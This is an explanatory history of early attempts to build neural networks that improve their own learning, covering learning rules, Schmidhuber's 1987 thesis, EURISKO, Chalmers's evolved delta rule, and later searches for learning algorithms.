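# Early attempts at self-improving neural networks, 1987 to 1997

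## What does it mean for a neural network to improve its own learning?

A neural network is a computer model, loosely patterned on the brain, that learns from examples. The person who builds one normally writes the procedure by which it learns, and that procedure stays the same however much the network learns. Between 1987 and 1997, a few researchers tried to change this. They included Jürgen Schmidhuber in Munich, Samy and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher of mind, at Indiana University. Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell took an unusual approach, using networks whose connections never change. The work stalled in the late 1990s, and the idea attracted wide interest again only around 2016.

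These researchers meant different things by a network that improves its own learning, and the differences are easier to see after a description of how an ordinary network works.

### Weights and learning rules

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has an adjustable strength called its weight. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adding up the products. Most networks then pass the sum through a function that limits it to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Input units take their values from outside the network, such as from the pixels of an image, and output units hold the result. The connections usually stay fixed, so the weights determine what the network does. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) defines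 learning as finding weights that make the network behave as desired.

A learning rule is the formula that sets how each weight changes after an example. For a single-layer network, where inputs connect straight to outputs, the standard formula is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff studied in 1960:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × input

Suppose the input is 1, the target is 1, the network's output is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 0.7, so the weight increases by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. If this is the unit's only connection and the unit applies no squashing function, the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and so does the output for the same input. A second presentation adds 0.175 and a third adds 0.0875, so the error halves each time. If the input had been 0, the weight would not have changed, because that connection would have contributed nothing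 to the error.

The learning rate makes a large difference here. At a rate of 0.01, each step removes one per cent of the remaining error. At a rate of 2, the weight alternates between 0.3 and 1.7 for ever. The delta rule doesn't supply a good value, so the designer has to pick one.

The formula itself matters at least as much. The textbook chapter *Learning in PDP Models* (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a 1980s name for this kind of model) compares the delta rule with the older Hebb rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. It tests both rules on a network with four inputs and one output that must learn four patterns. Under the Hebb rule, three of the four weights end at zero, and the network gives the same output for three patterns, even though one of them needs the opposite output. Under the delta rule, the same network comes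 very close to a perfect set of weights within 20 passes.

### Backpropagation, and what it left to the designer

The delta rule cannot train hidden units, which sit between a network's inputs and outputs, because the training examples give targets only for the outputs. Changing the learning rate does not fix this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, illustrate the need for hidden units with the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. No pair of weights from the inputs to the output achieves this. Adding one hidden unit solves the problem if that unit switches on only when both inputs are on and then strongly suppresses the output.

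Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error. A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer and compares the outputs with the targets. A backward pass then gives every unit an error signal. For an output unit, the signal is the target minus the output, times the slope of the unit's squashing function. For a hidden unit, it is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and that sum is multiplied by the hidden unit's own slope. Each weight then changes by the learning rate times the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activation, just as in the delta rule. This is a form of gradient descent, which moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

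Backpropagation also works for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can carry information from one step to the next. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats each time step as another layer of a layered network, with the same weights in every layer. The error signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps, a problem later called the vanishing gradient.

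With backpropagation, a network's hidden units found useful features during training, whereas people had often fixed the intermediate feature detectors of earlier networks by hand. The designer still chose the formula for changing the weights and its constants. One network in the 1986 paper took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns to learn to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9 (momentum carries over part of the previous weight change). Another, which learned the relationships in two family trees, used a learning rate of 0.005 and a momentum of 0.5 for 20 sweeps, then 0.01 and 0.9, and also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change.

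Researchers designed a network's wiring as well as its learning rule, but by 1989 several groups were already searching for good wiring automatically. Much less work had gone into searching for learning rules. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) observed that studies combining simulated evolution with learning had fixed the learning process in advance, usually as backpropagation, and had let evolution choose only the network's starting state. In 1993, Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* still described the weight changes of traditional networks as produced by "hard-wired algorithms".

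### The inner loop and the outer loop

Improving a learning rule takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network learns one task. The outer loop changes how the network learns and tests each change on many tasks. Suppose someone trains a network on twenty tasks using the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, starting each task from new random weights, and records the average error after ten passes. They then repeat this with a rate of 0.5 and keep the rate with the lower error. The forty training runs are the inner loop, and the comparison is a crude outer loop. If the formula also varies, and not just the rate, the outer loop is searching for a learning rule.

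Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write this as one optimisation nested in another. In slightly simplified form:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{meta}(\theta_i^*(\omega)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{task}_i(\theta, \omega)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ω for whatever determines how it learns, such as a learning rate, a set of starting weights, or a whole formula. The inner loop, on the right, finds the best weights for task *i* given ω. The outer loop, on the left, looks for the ω that produces the best trained networks, normally judged on examples they did not train on. The inner loop cannot change ω.

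A learning rule that does well on the tasks used to find it may do badly on others, particularly if those tasks were few. Task generalisation is how well the rule works on other tasks. If it is poor, the outer loop has found a trick that is specific to the tasks it used.

This is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn, which means learning that improves the learning process itself, but the term is used loosely. In *Meta-Learning* (2018), Vanschoren applies it to any learning based on experience with other tasks. Sebastian Thrun, who worked on the subject in the 1990s, required that performance on a family of tasks improve with the number of tasks seen. A network could meet this requirement simply by reusing features from one task in the next. Hospedales and colleagues require an explicit outer objective and an inner algorithm optimised directly against it, so they would exclude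 the crude comparison of two learning rates above.

### Five forms, from modest to ambitious

The most modest form, step-size adaptation, keeps the learning rule and adjusts only its learning rates. Jacobs (1987), in *Increased Rates of Convergence Through Learning Rate Adaptation*, proposed giving each weight its own rate, which could vary over time. According to Willamette University's teaching page *Delta-Bar-Delta (Jacobs)*, a weight's rate rises while its gradient has the same sign as the gradient's recent average, and falls when the signs differ. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, adjusted the delta rule's rates from experience, with one rate per input. On certain tasks that drift over time, his method found the optimal rates and outperformed the ordinary delta rule. The designer still writes the formulas for updating the weights and the rates, and must set the one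 free parameter in Sutton's method.

In rule search, the outer loop looks for the learning rule itself. Chalmers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate rules and breeds new ones from the more successful. In *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule*, Bengio, Bengio and colleagues (1997) used a parametric learning rule, a function with adjustable numbers, and tuned those numbers with standard optimisation methods. Rule search determines much more than a learning rate, but the designer still supplies the search method, the tasks, the way of scoring them and the set of possible rules. Chalmers, for instance, let a weight change depend only on four quantities available at the connection, so his search could not find a rule that needed anything else.

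Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate the learning algorithms that work by changing weights. Such a network stores what it learns in its activity. In the worked example above, the delta rule raised a weight from 0.3 to 0.65. A recurrent network could instead have a unit that holds the value 0.3 by feeding its own activation back to itself, and other units that compute the error and push the held value up to 0.65. The two networks would behave alike from outside. The recurrent network's fixed weights encode the learning algorithm, and the designer chooses those weights. Cotter and Conwell demonstrated the theorem by converting a backpropagation network into fixed-weight form.

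Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993 drops the restriction on weights. It uses some of its input and output units to read and change its own weights, including those that control the reading and changing. It can therefore, in principle, change both how it learns and how it changes its learning. In this form, called self-modification, the designer provides the channels through which the network accesses its weights, the measure of error, and an initial gradient-based algorithm.

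The last form adds self-evaluation, in which the system checks its changes to itself against experience because they may well make it worse. The main example is Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which keeps a change only while reward per unit of time has risen since the system made it, and otherwise undoes it. The designer sets the reward and the test.

### Which of them count as self-improvement

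Writers often group all five under one label, such as "learning to learn" or "self-improving". Hospedales and colleagues trace the field to Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, list the Bengios' rule search beside the self-referential systems, and count learning-rate tuning as meta-learning when it meets their conditions. This grouping is reasonable if the question is whether learning gets better. Self-improvement in the strict sense also requires that the part making the improvements can itself be improved.

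The three more modest forms do not meet that standard. Suppose a genetic algorithm finds a learning rule twice as fast as the old one. Each trial may now take less time, but the new rule does not affect how the algorithm picks its next candidates. Sutton's formula for adjusting rates likewise stays the same. In Cotter and Conwell's construction, the activity changes constantly, but the learning algorithm, stored in the weights, does not.

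Recurrent networks are general computers, so it seems that a sufficiently elaborate one could store an entire learning algorithm in its activity and revise it there without changing any weights. The distinction between fixed-weight learning and self-modification therefore reflects what people built more than what such networks could do in theory.

Self-modification and self-evaluation meet the stricter standard because the changes can reach the machinery that makes them. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, call this recursive self-improvement and, like the 1993 paper, qualify the claim with "in principle". Both forms still depend partly on the designer. An ordinary gradient method chooses the self-referential network's initial weights, and an error measure that the network did not choose determines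 whether its later changes count as improvements. The success-story algorithm uses a test that the system should not be able to rewrite, because it could then pass by making the test easier.

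## What did Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis propose, and what did it show?

Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis (roughly equivalent to a master's thesis) at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), proposed a system that would work on improving how it learned, as well as on other problems.

In the abstract of *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber wrote that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning. A learner needs many strategies, each suited to a certain context and drawing on what the learner already knows. For instance, someone memorising foreign words might repeat them at intervals, while someone learning chess might review lost games. Because these strategies and the conditions that should trigger them are so rich and complicated, Schmidhuber thought the obvious solution was to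 have the system learn the strategies too.

Every problem then becomes at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. Improving a strategy is also a problem, so the same reasoning applies again. For example, a program that has to sort lists of numbers can look for a better sorting procedure, a better way of finding sorting procedures, or a better way of improving how it finds them. Schmidhuber saw no reason to stop at the first of these "meta-levels".

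The only approach Schmidhuber could see was to apply some initial strategies to themselves, so that better ones could evolve. The system needs a representation of itself that lets it inspect and change all its relevant parts. It also needs some kind of evolutionary pressure that forces it to organise itself in a way that makes sense in its environment. Without such pressure, a program that can rewrite itself will mostly damage itself. Schmidhuber connected these ideas with the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children revise their ways of thinking when these don't fit their experience.

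### EURISKO and CYRANO

Schmidhuber drew on two areas of AI that seemed to have little in common. One was work on neural networks, genetic algorithms and other general-purpose methods that need little knowledge of the problem. The other was symbolic AI, whose programs work on explicit rules and concepts. He singled out two of these programs, EURISKO and CYRANO.

Douglas Lenat of Stanford conceived EURISKO in 1976 as the successor to AM, a program that explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM eventually stopped making discoveries because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. He therefore decided to have EURISKO explore heuristics as another subject.

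This turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected. AM had worked by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, and often a harmful one. Lenat's solution was a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled entries, called slots, instead of writing it as a single piece of code. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares a EURISKO concept to a box of slots. The box for an energy gun in a war game, for example, has one slot that classes it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon. Once heuristics were written this way, small changes to them usually produced something meaningful.

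Lenat ran EURISKO in eight domains, including number theory, the design of fleets for a naval game, the design of three-dimensional computer chips, and the discovery of heuristics that help the system discover heuristics. He also stored the program's control loop, which picked a topic, then a task, then a heuristic to apply, as a set of concepts that EURISKO could edit like any other. One practical benefit was that EURISKO recorded how long each part of itself took to run, so it could detect, for example, that a rule's quick preliminary test was slower than its full test, and correct the rule. Lenat had originally made the control code editable so that the program could rewrite it, but he reported that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

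Ken Haase developed CYRANO at MIT. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) described it as a "thoughtful reimplementation" of EURISKO. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its discoveries to make more. He called this requirement closure, and AM had violated it in its best-known success. One of AM's heuristics replaced every item in a list with the same token, so that any two lists of equal length became identical. Lenat recognised the results as numbers and named them accordingly. But the heuristic could recognise only a few simple, predefined kinds of grouping, and the numbers it produced had no structure it could work on. The heuristic fired only once. Haase designed CYRANO's version to produce a class, such as the class of all lists with five elements, which the program could then group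 again.

Schmidhuber's demand that strategies should feed back onto themselves is close to Haase's closure, applied to ways of learning as well as to concepts. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the thesis stressed that systems like EURISKO owed much of their success to the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive heuristics by hand. AM depended on Lenat in the same way when he named its "numbers". If a person has to decide which changes are good, the system improves no faster than that person can read its output. Schmidhuber intended evolutionary pressure to make these decisions automatically.

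### Meta-evolution

Schmidhuber's first approach grew out of a lab course. In 1986 he, D. Dickmanns and A. Winklhofer wrote a genetic algorithm that evolved Prolog programs to solve simple tasks, a technique now known as genetic programming. It made new programs from the better ones in its pool by randomly changing part of a program (mutation) or combining parts of two programs (crossover). Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, called these operations trivial, and he developed the scheme he named meta-evolution to improve on them.

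Meta-evolution also evolves the procedures that modify programs. Mutation and crossover take in programs and output programs, so a program can perform them, and a genetic algorithm can breed such a program. Meta-evolution therefore keeps a second pool of programs that modify other programs. Each is rewarded according to how well the programs it modifies then perform. A third pool contains programs that modify those in the second, and they are rewarded in the same way. The hierarchy can in principle grow without limit.

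An editor that had learned, for example, to leave working loops alone and vary only the numbers inside them would waste far fewer trials than blind mutation. But finding such an editor takes many runs. Suppose that scoring a program on the original task takes one run, and that judging an editor fairly means trying it on 50 programs. Judging one editor then takes 50 runs. Judging a program that edits editors, by the quality of 50 editors it has produced, takes 2,500 runs, and judging a program one level higher takes 125,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and a clever implementation could reuse many of the runs, but the number needed still multiplies with every level.

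Any real machine also has a limited number of levels. New members of the highest pool must then come from a fixed procedure, most simply the blind mutation and crossover that the scheme was meant to replace. A finite hierarchy therefore never achieves self-improvement in the strict sense.

### One language for every level

Schmidhuber came to find the explicit stack of levels unnatural. As an alternative, he explored collapsing all the levels into one in the thesis, using a language whose programs can refer to and change programs written in it. Instructions that act on the task and instructions that alter other instructions are then of the same kind, and the latter can alter themselves, so there is no top level left for the designer to set in advance.

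Schmidhuber named the systems self-referential associating learning mechanisms, or SALMs, and called the prototypes PSALMs. They learned by reinforcement, receiving a reward for doing well but never seeing a correct answer. To illustrate the idea, he implemented a simple language that could extend itself, then put pressure on it to organise itself.

In the abstract, Schmidhuber reported "a few empirical results" from running his language, but said they could not show concrete cases of self-reference, the behaviour the language was built to bring out. He explained that the machines available to him were clearly too weak to make "semantic self-reference" likely to arise within a reasonable time. By this term he presumably meant a program that refers to its own parts in a way that reflects what those parts do. He presented the thesis as a source of inspiration and did not claim it was a practical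 guide to universal learning.

A shortage of computing power may well have been part of the trouble, but the small experiment could not show whether the machine was too slow or the method was flawed. In his 1994 account, Schmidhuber identified a different problem, writing that the thesis had offered "no convincing global credit assignment strategy". Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to a later success, and it is especially hard for a system that modifies itself. If a program changes itself a thousand times and then starts to do better, the useful change could be the last one, or the third, which made the last one possible. A faster machine would have produced more changes without making it easier to identify the useful ones. Schmidhuber was already aware of this problem in 1987, because the catalogue entry for the thesis lists among its keywords the bucket brigade,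 a scheme in which each rule passes some of its reward back to the rules that prepared the way for it. But he later judged that he had not solved the problem, and it became the starting point for his work from 1994 onwards.

### The priority question

In his January 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber described the thesis as the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". How accurate this description is depends mostly on what counts as "concrete".

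The best-known forerunner is the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He gave no procedure for bringing this about, and Schmidhuber lists his contribution under "informal remarks" in his slides. Ren and colleagues also describe Good's explosion as an idea without an algorithm, and date early work on concrete algorithms to the 1987 thesis. Schmidhuber is one of their co-authors, so their account adds little independent support. Hospedales and colleagues, who wrote their survey without him, make the narrower claim that meta-learning first appeared in the literature in 1987.

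Some earlier methods also tuned themselves. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, a form of simulated evolution in which the mutation rate can adapt during the search. Schmidhuber excludes such methods because he considers adjusting a few numbers in a fixed algorithm much less than learning a new algorithm, and by the strict standard he is right.

EURISKO is a more serious rival. Few published sources dispute Schmidhuber's claim, and the closest thing to a challenge is an entry on the discussion site LessWrong that calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems, because it consisted of heuristics that modified themselves. Lenat published his account four years before the thesis. By then EURISKO was already searching for heuristics that help to find heuristics, and it could edit its own control loop. It had also achieved real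 successes, whereas the thesis reported only a small demonstration. But Lenat never released the code, which became public only after his death in 2023, so for forty years outsiders had to rely largely on his reports.

Schmidhuber responded to the comparison with EURISKO in a 1994 footnote. He wrote that EURISKO and all the other earlier approaches he knew of were quite limited, with many essential aspects that could not be modified, or lacked a convincing credit assignment strategy, or both. The first criticism fits EURISKO only in part. Lenat had deliberately let the program modify its control code, but it broke the code whenever it tried to make a change. The second criticism is stronger, because Lenat did much of the judging himself. But Schmidhuber conceded in the same report that his own 1987 system had no convincing strategy either, so credit assignment can't be what puts the thesis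 ahead of EURISKO.

The strongest part of the thesis is its design, a general method with no limit on the number of levels and an automatic score where EURISKO had relied on a person. The 2017 wording is therefore defensible as a claim about designs, but it would be wrong as a claim about working systems. EURISKO came earlier and did more, and Schmidhuber could not demonstrate that anything in the 1987 experiments improved its own means of improvement.

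### A network that the thesis did not contain

Later descriptions have credited the thesis with something different. After mentioning 1987, Hospedales and colleagues explain that self-referential learning involves training neural networks that receive their own weights as inputs and predict updates to those weights. They add that Schmidhuber proposed to learn the model itself using evolutionary algorithms. A reader would naturally conclude that the 1987 thesis contained a network that predicts updates to its own weights.

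Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis did not propose a neural network that changes its own weights. Neural networks were one of his sources, and he argued in passing that they have more in common with object-oriented programming than people usually assume. But his illustration was a small language, and his meta-evolution worked on programs. The network that reads and changes its own weights dates from 1992 and 1993. His 1994 history of his own ideas introduces it as "later work", after the two schemes from the thesis, and his 2020 overview gives the same order. In the 1993 paper, he presented it as the first "introspective" neural net with potential control over all of its adjustable parameters, which he would probably not have done if he had built one in 1987. He also trained the 1993 network by gradient descent, whereas the thesis used evolutionary algorithms. The survey appears to have merged the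 thesis with the later network.

Schmidhuber wanted the system to change its whole learning procedure. Another error understates this aim. The history *Intelligence is not Artificial* correctly reports that he used genetic algorithms for learning how to learn, but says that the thesis pioneered training a meta-learner to optimise a learner's hyper-parameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate. In his 1994 report, Schmidhuber refused to call genetic algorithms that adjust the learning rates of neural networks "self-referential", because the extra level typically just defers the credit assignment problem.

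## Could simulated evolution find a learning rule?

Three years after Schmidhuber's thesis, Chalmers tried simulated evolution on a much smaller problem. He fixed everything except one formula, the rule that changes the weights of a single-layer network. Starting from random rules, a genetic algorithm found good ones, and in about a fifth of his runs it arrived at the delta rule.

Chalmers was interested in designing algorithms and in how learning might have evolved in animals. An animal whose surroundings never change can inherit the right behaviour, but one that may be born into many different surroundings does better if it inherits a way of learning. Chalmers's genetic algorithm bred strings of bits, called genomes, that described only how a network's weights should change. Each network began with random weights between −1 and 1, so a rule could score well only if it worked from many starting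 points.

### A rule in 35 bits

Every connection uses the same formula, built from the four quantities available at the connection: the activation of the input unit (*a*), the activation of the output unit (*o*), the target (*t*) and the current weight (*w*). The formula takes a weighted sum of these four and their six pairwise products, then multiplies it by a scale factor:

$$\Delta w = k_0(k_1w + k_2a + k_3o + k_4t + k_5wa + k_6wo + k_7wt + k_8ao + k_9at + k_{10}ot)$$

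Finding a learning rule then means choosing eleven numbers. The first five bits of the genome encode the scale factor, with one bit for its sign and four for its size, which is either zero or a power of two from 1/256 to 64. Each of the other ten coefficients takes three bits, one for the sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4.

One possible genome is

11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

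The leading 1 means that the scale factor is positive. The next four digits, 1011, are the number 11 in binary, which the code converts to 2 to the power 11 − 9, or 4. Of the ten coefficients, only two are not zero: 010 stands for −2 and 110 for +2. The rule is therefore

$$\Delta w = 4(-2ao + 2at) = 8a(t - o)$$

This is the delta rule, input times error, with a learning rate of 8. In the earlier one-connection example, a rate this high would make the weight swing ever more widely. Chalmers's output units had a squashing function that kept the output between 0 and 1, and he capped the weights at 20, so high rates did much less harm.

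### Breeding the rules

Chalmers needed tasks that a single-layer network can learn. Such tasks are linearly separable, which means that some weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold for exactly those patterns that should switch the output on. Exclusive-or is not linearly separable. Chalmers prepared 30 suitable tasks, each with two to seven inputs and one output. In one, the network had to detect whether the fifth input was on, and in another it had to recognise a single pattern.

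For each run, Chalmers picked 20 tasks at random and kept the other ten for a later test. To score a rule, he created a new network for each of the 20 tasks, let the rule adjust its weights for ten epochs (passes through the task's examples), and measured how far the network's outputs were from the targets. A score of 50 per cent meant the network had learned nothing. Ten epochs is so few that even the delta rule scores only about 98 per cent. Chalmers measured the error on the same examples the network had trained on, so the score measured how well a rule could fit a task, not how well the network would handle new examples.

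The population always contained 40 genomes. In each generation, higher-scoring genomes had a greater chance of being copied, 80 per cent of the copies swapped a stretch of bits with a partner, and every bit had a one per cent chance of flipping. The best genome always survived unchanged. A run lasted 1,000 generations.

The rules in the first generation scored between 40 and 60 per cent. The best score then rose quickly, and after 1,000 generations the winners of ten runs averaged 92.3 per cent, with 79.2 per cent in the worst run. Simplified, the ten winning rules were these:

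| Winning rule | Runs | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule: 4*a*(*t* − *o*) and *a*(*t* − *o*) | 2 | 98.0, 89.6 |
| 8(*a* − 0.5)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 98.3 |
| 4(*a* − 0.25)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 97.6 |
| 0.25(1 + *w* + 4*a*)(*t* − *o*) | 1 | 89.8 |
| 0.25(−*a* − 2*o* + 4*t* − 2*ao* + 4*at* − 2*ot*) | 3 | 94.3, 93.2, 92.9 |
| Two other formulas | 2 | 89.8, 79.2 |

Half of the winning rules contain the error, *t* − *o*, as a factor, although the coding was not biased towards it. The two versions of the delta rule differ only in learning rate, and the slower one scored more than eight points lower because ten epochs were too few for it.

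The rule that scored 98.3 per cent amounts to the delta rule with an inactive input counted as −1 instead of 0. Its narrow lead over the delta rule means little, because the choice of tasks and the random starting weights can shift a score by more than a point. The formula that won three runs, for example, scored from 92.9 to 94.3 per cent.

That formula is also an example of how the search got stuck. Three separate populations settled on the same six terms, a combination no one would be likely to write by hand. When an input is on and the output already matches the target, the formula still changes the weight by a quarter, upwards if the target is 1 and downwards if it is 0. It works fairly well anyway. To turn it into the delta rule, four of its coefficients would have to become zero and the other two would have to match, and the steps in between were probably worse than the formula.

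### One task or many

Chalmers then tested the winning rules on the ten tasks he had held back. They averaged 91.9 per cent, almost the same as the 92.3 per cent on the 20 tasks used to evolve them, so their success was not limited to those 20.

He also varied the number of tasks used in breeding, with ten runs for each number. With a single task, the winning rules scored 89.7 per cent on that task and 53 per cent on others, barely above chance. The score on new tasks rose as he added more, and with about ten tasks it nearly matched the score on the breeding tasks.

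The score on the breeding tasks stayed near 90 per cent however many tasks there were, so it did not show that a rule bred on one task was useless on others. Chalmers had expected a single task to be easier. He tentatively suggested that one task can be learned fairly well in many different ways, which makes a population more likely to settle on a mediocre rule and stay there.

This experiment was an early and clear measurement of task generalisation, but over a narrow range. The new tasks came from the same pool as the old ones, all were small and linearly separable, and the network always had a single layer. Ten varied tasks were enough to produce a general rule for that family of problems, but the experiment did not test how many would be needed to produce a rule for larger networks.

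### What the search cost

If all of Chalmers's tasks had 12 examples, like the eight he printed in full, one generation would have taken 40 rules × 20 tasks × 10 epochs × 12 examples, or 96,000 presentations of an example, and 1,000 generations would have taken 96 million. The actual number was lower because successful rules reappear often, and once a rule had appeared 15 times in a run, Chalmers stored its average score and stopped testing it.

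Chalmers kept the experiment simple partly to save computation. Training one network on one task took 120 presentations, and a single evolutionary run trained networks up to 800,000 times to find a learning rule for networks with at most seven inputs. The symmetry-detecting network of 1986 needed 91,200 presentations, so the same search on networks that slow to train would have needed about 73 billion.

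### The coding problem

Chalmers himself raised the obvious objection that his coding included the delta rule from the start, and he admitted that this was "not entirely coincidental". He argued that a good rule for single-layer networks happens to be simple, so he could include it among the possibilities without making the set too arbitrary.

Thirty-five bits allow about 34 billion genomes, and 23,040 of them, or roughly one in 1.5 million, decode to the delta rule with some positive learning rate. A run examined at most 40,000 genomes, so random guessing would have found the delta rule in nearly 3 per cent of runs. Chalmers's genetic algorithm found it in perhaps 20 per cent. Evolution clearly helped, but Chalmers had already made the search much easier by choosing those four quantities and limiting the formula to their products.

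Evolution could not find backpropagation with Chalmers's coding, because a hidden unit's error signal depends on the units it feeds, and none of his four quantities carries that information. Chalmers thought that evolving backpropagation would take either a very complex coding or a simple one "rigged in advance" to allow it. This limitation matters most when nobody knows what a good rule looks like. The method would be most useful then, but nobody would know what the coding should include.

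Chalmers suggested genetic programming as one solution, because its candidates can grow to any size, and the Bengio brothers and Jocelyn Cloutier tried it in 1994. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) extended formulas like Chalmers's to deeper networks, though they used gradient descent instead of evolution. Their rules were still less accurate than backpropagation, at 67 per cent against 71 per cent on one small task.

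In 1991 José Fontanari and Ronny Meir reported a similar experiment on single-layer networks whose weights could take only two values. The delta rule does not suit such networks because it relies on small adjustments. Their genetic algorithm found directed drift, a rule that Santosh Venkatesh had recently proposed. Among rules that use only local information and learn from one example at a time, directed drift performed best in highly varied environments. Together, the two experiments make it less likely that Chalmers's algorithm found the delta rule by luck. In both cases, though, a person had already discovered the rule that the algorithm found.

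### Evolutionary search since then

Early researchers limited their search to the learning rule to save computation, and the subject had hardly been revisited since the early 1990s, according to *AutoML-Zero*, a post by Real and Liang (2020) on Google's research blog. In the accompanying paper, also titled *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve a whole learning algorithm, starting from empty programs. Mutation inserted, removed or altered instructions drawn from 65 operations of roughly high-school mathematics, which did not include derivatives.

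In one experiment they generated data with small two-layer networks. When the search used a single task, it produced a program with the correct weights written into it. When it used 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. Chalmers had seen the same effect of using a single task on a much easier problem, and he had thought backpropagation very difficult to encode.

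The charge of rigging still applies in part, because in this experiment Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of the programs. They then lifted those restrictions and ran up to 10,000 processes for five days. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of images correctly, against 82.2 per cent for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had not yet evolved a fundamentally new algorithm.

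The most useful product of this line of work so far is probably Lion, an optimiser, which is a formula that turns the gradients from backpropagation into weight changes. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it by evolving programs that started as AdamW, a standard optimiser designed by people (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). Lion keeps a running average of the gradients and uses only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount before a small correction that shrinks large weights. Google has used it in the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. On some large language and image-text datasets, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant.

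Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten duplicated earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. That is fewer than the 40,000 genomes in one of Chalmers's runs, but each test took more computation. A test could take up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and the whole project used about 3,000 chip-days.

Chen and colleagues also ran into a larger version of the problem Chalmers had with single tasks. A program's score on the small search tasks could keep rising while its performance on a task about 500 times larger fell. They called this meta-overfitting. To deal with it, they tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks before choosing one.

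Searches on the scale of Chalmers's now take little computing time. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved 50 genomes for 50 generations on small image tasks in about 13 hours on one graphics processor. Each genome was a weighted sum of ready-made terms, much like Chalmers's formula. The best evolved optimiser beat Adam, which AdamW modifies, by 2.6 per cent overall. The result comes from a single run, and Marfinetz did not compare the optimiser with Lion.

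Recent searches use a language model instead of random mutation to propose changes to the code. Random changes usually break a complicated program, as Lenat had found with EURISKO's heuristics, but a language model can rewrite a whole component coherently. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) starts from standard algorithms for games with several players and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to edit the better candidates.

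In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) took on the coding problem more directly. When the search stalls repeatedly, their system can add new operations to the language in which it writes optimisers. The additions are small combinations that a fixed compiler must accept, so the designers still set the outer limits. The resulting optimiser beat Muon, a strong recent competitor, on the team's own benchmark.

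Chalmers expected evolution to be more useful in reinforcement learning, where good algorithms were harder to find, than in the supervised learning he studied. Much of the newest work is on reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) barred the language model from using several standard mechanisms, so that the search could not simply return a known algorithm.

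Testing one candidate took 25 training runs, and a generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The researchers tested the two final algorithms on five control problems that the search had not used. On one problem, the better of the two scored 248 and the best standard method scored 95, but on another they scored 1,604 and 4,595. This test was easier than Chalmers's, because the researchers retuned each algorithm's constants for every problem. Sygkounas and colleagues judged that the algorithms recombined existing mechanisms and were not fundamentally new kinds of update.

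The newest result is *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), in which a language model edits five components of a working reinforcement-learning program, first one at a time and then together. Short training runs eliminate most candidates, and only five finalists receive full training. This took about 87 GPU-hours for 230 candidates, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train them all fully.

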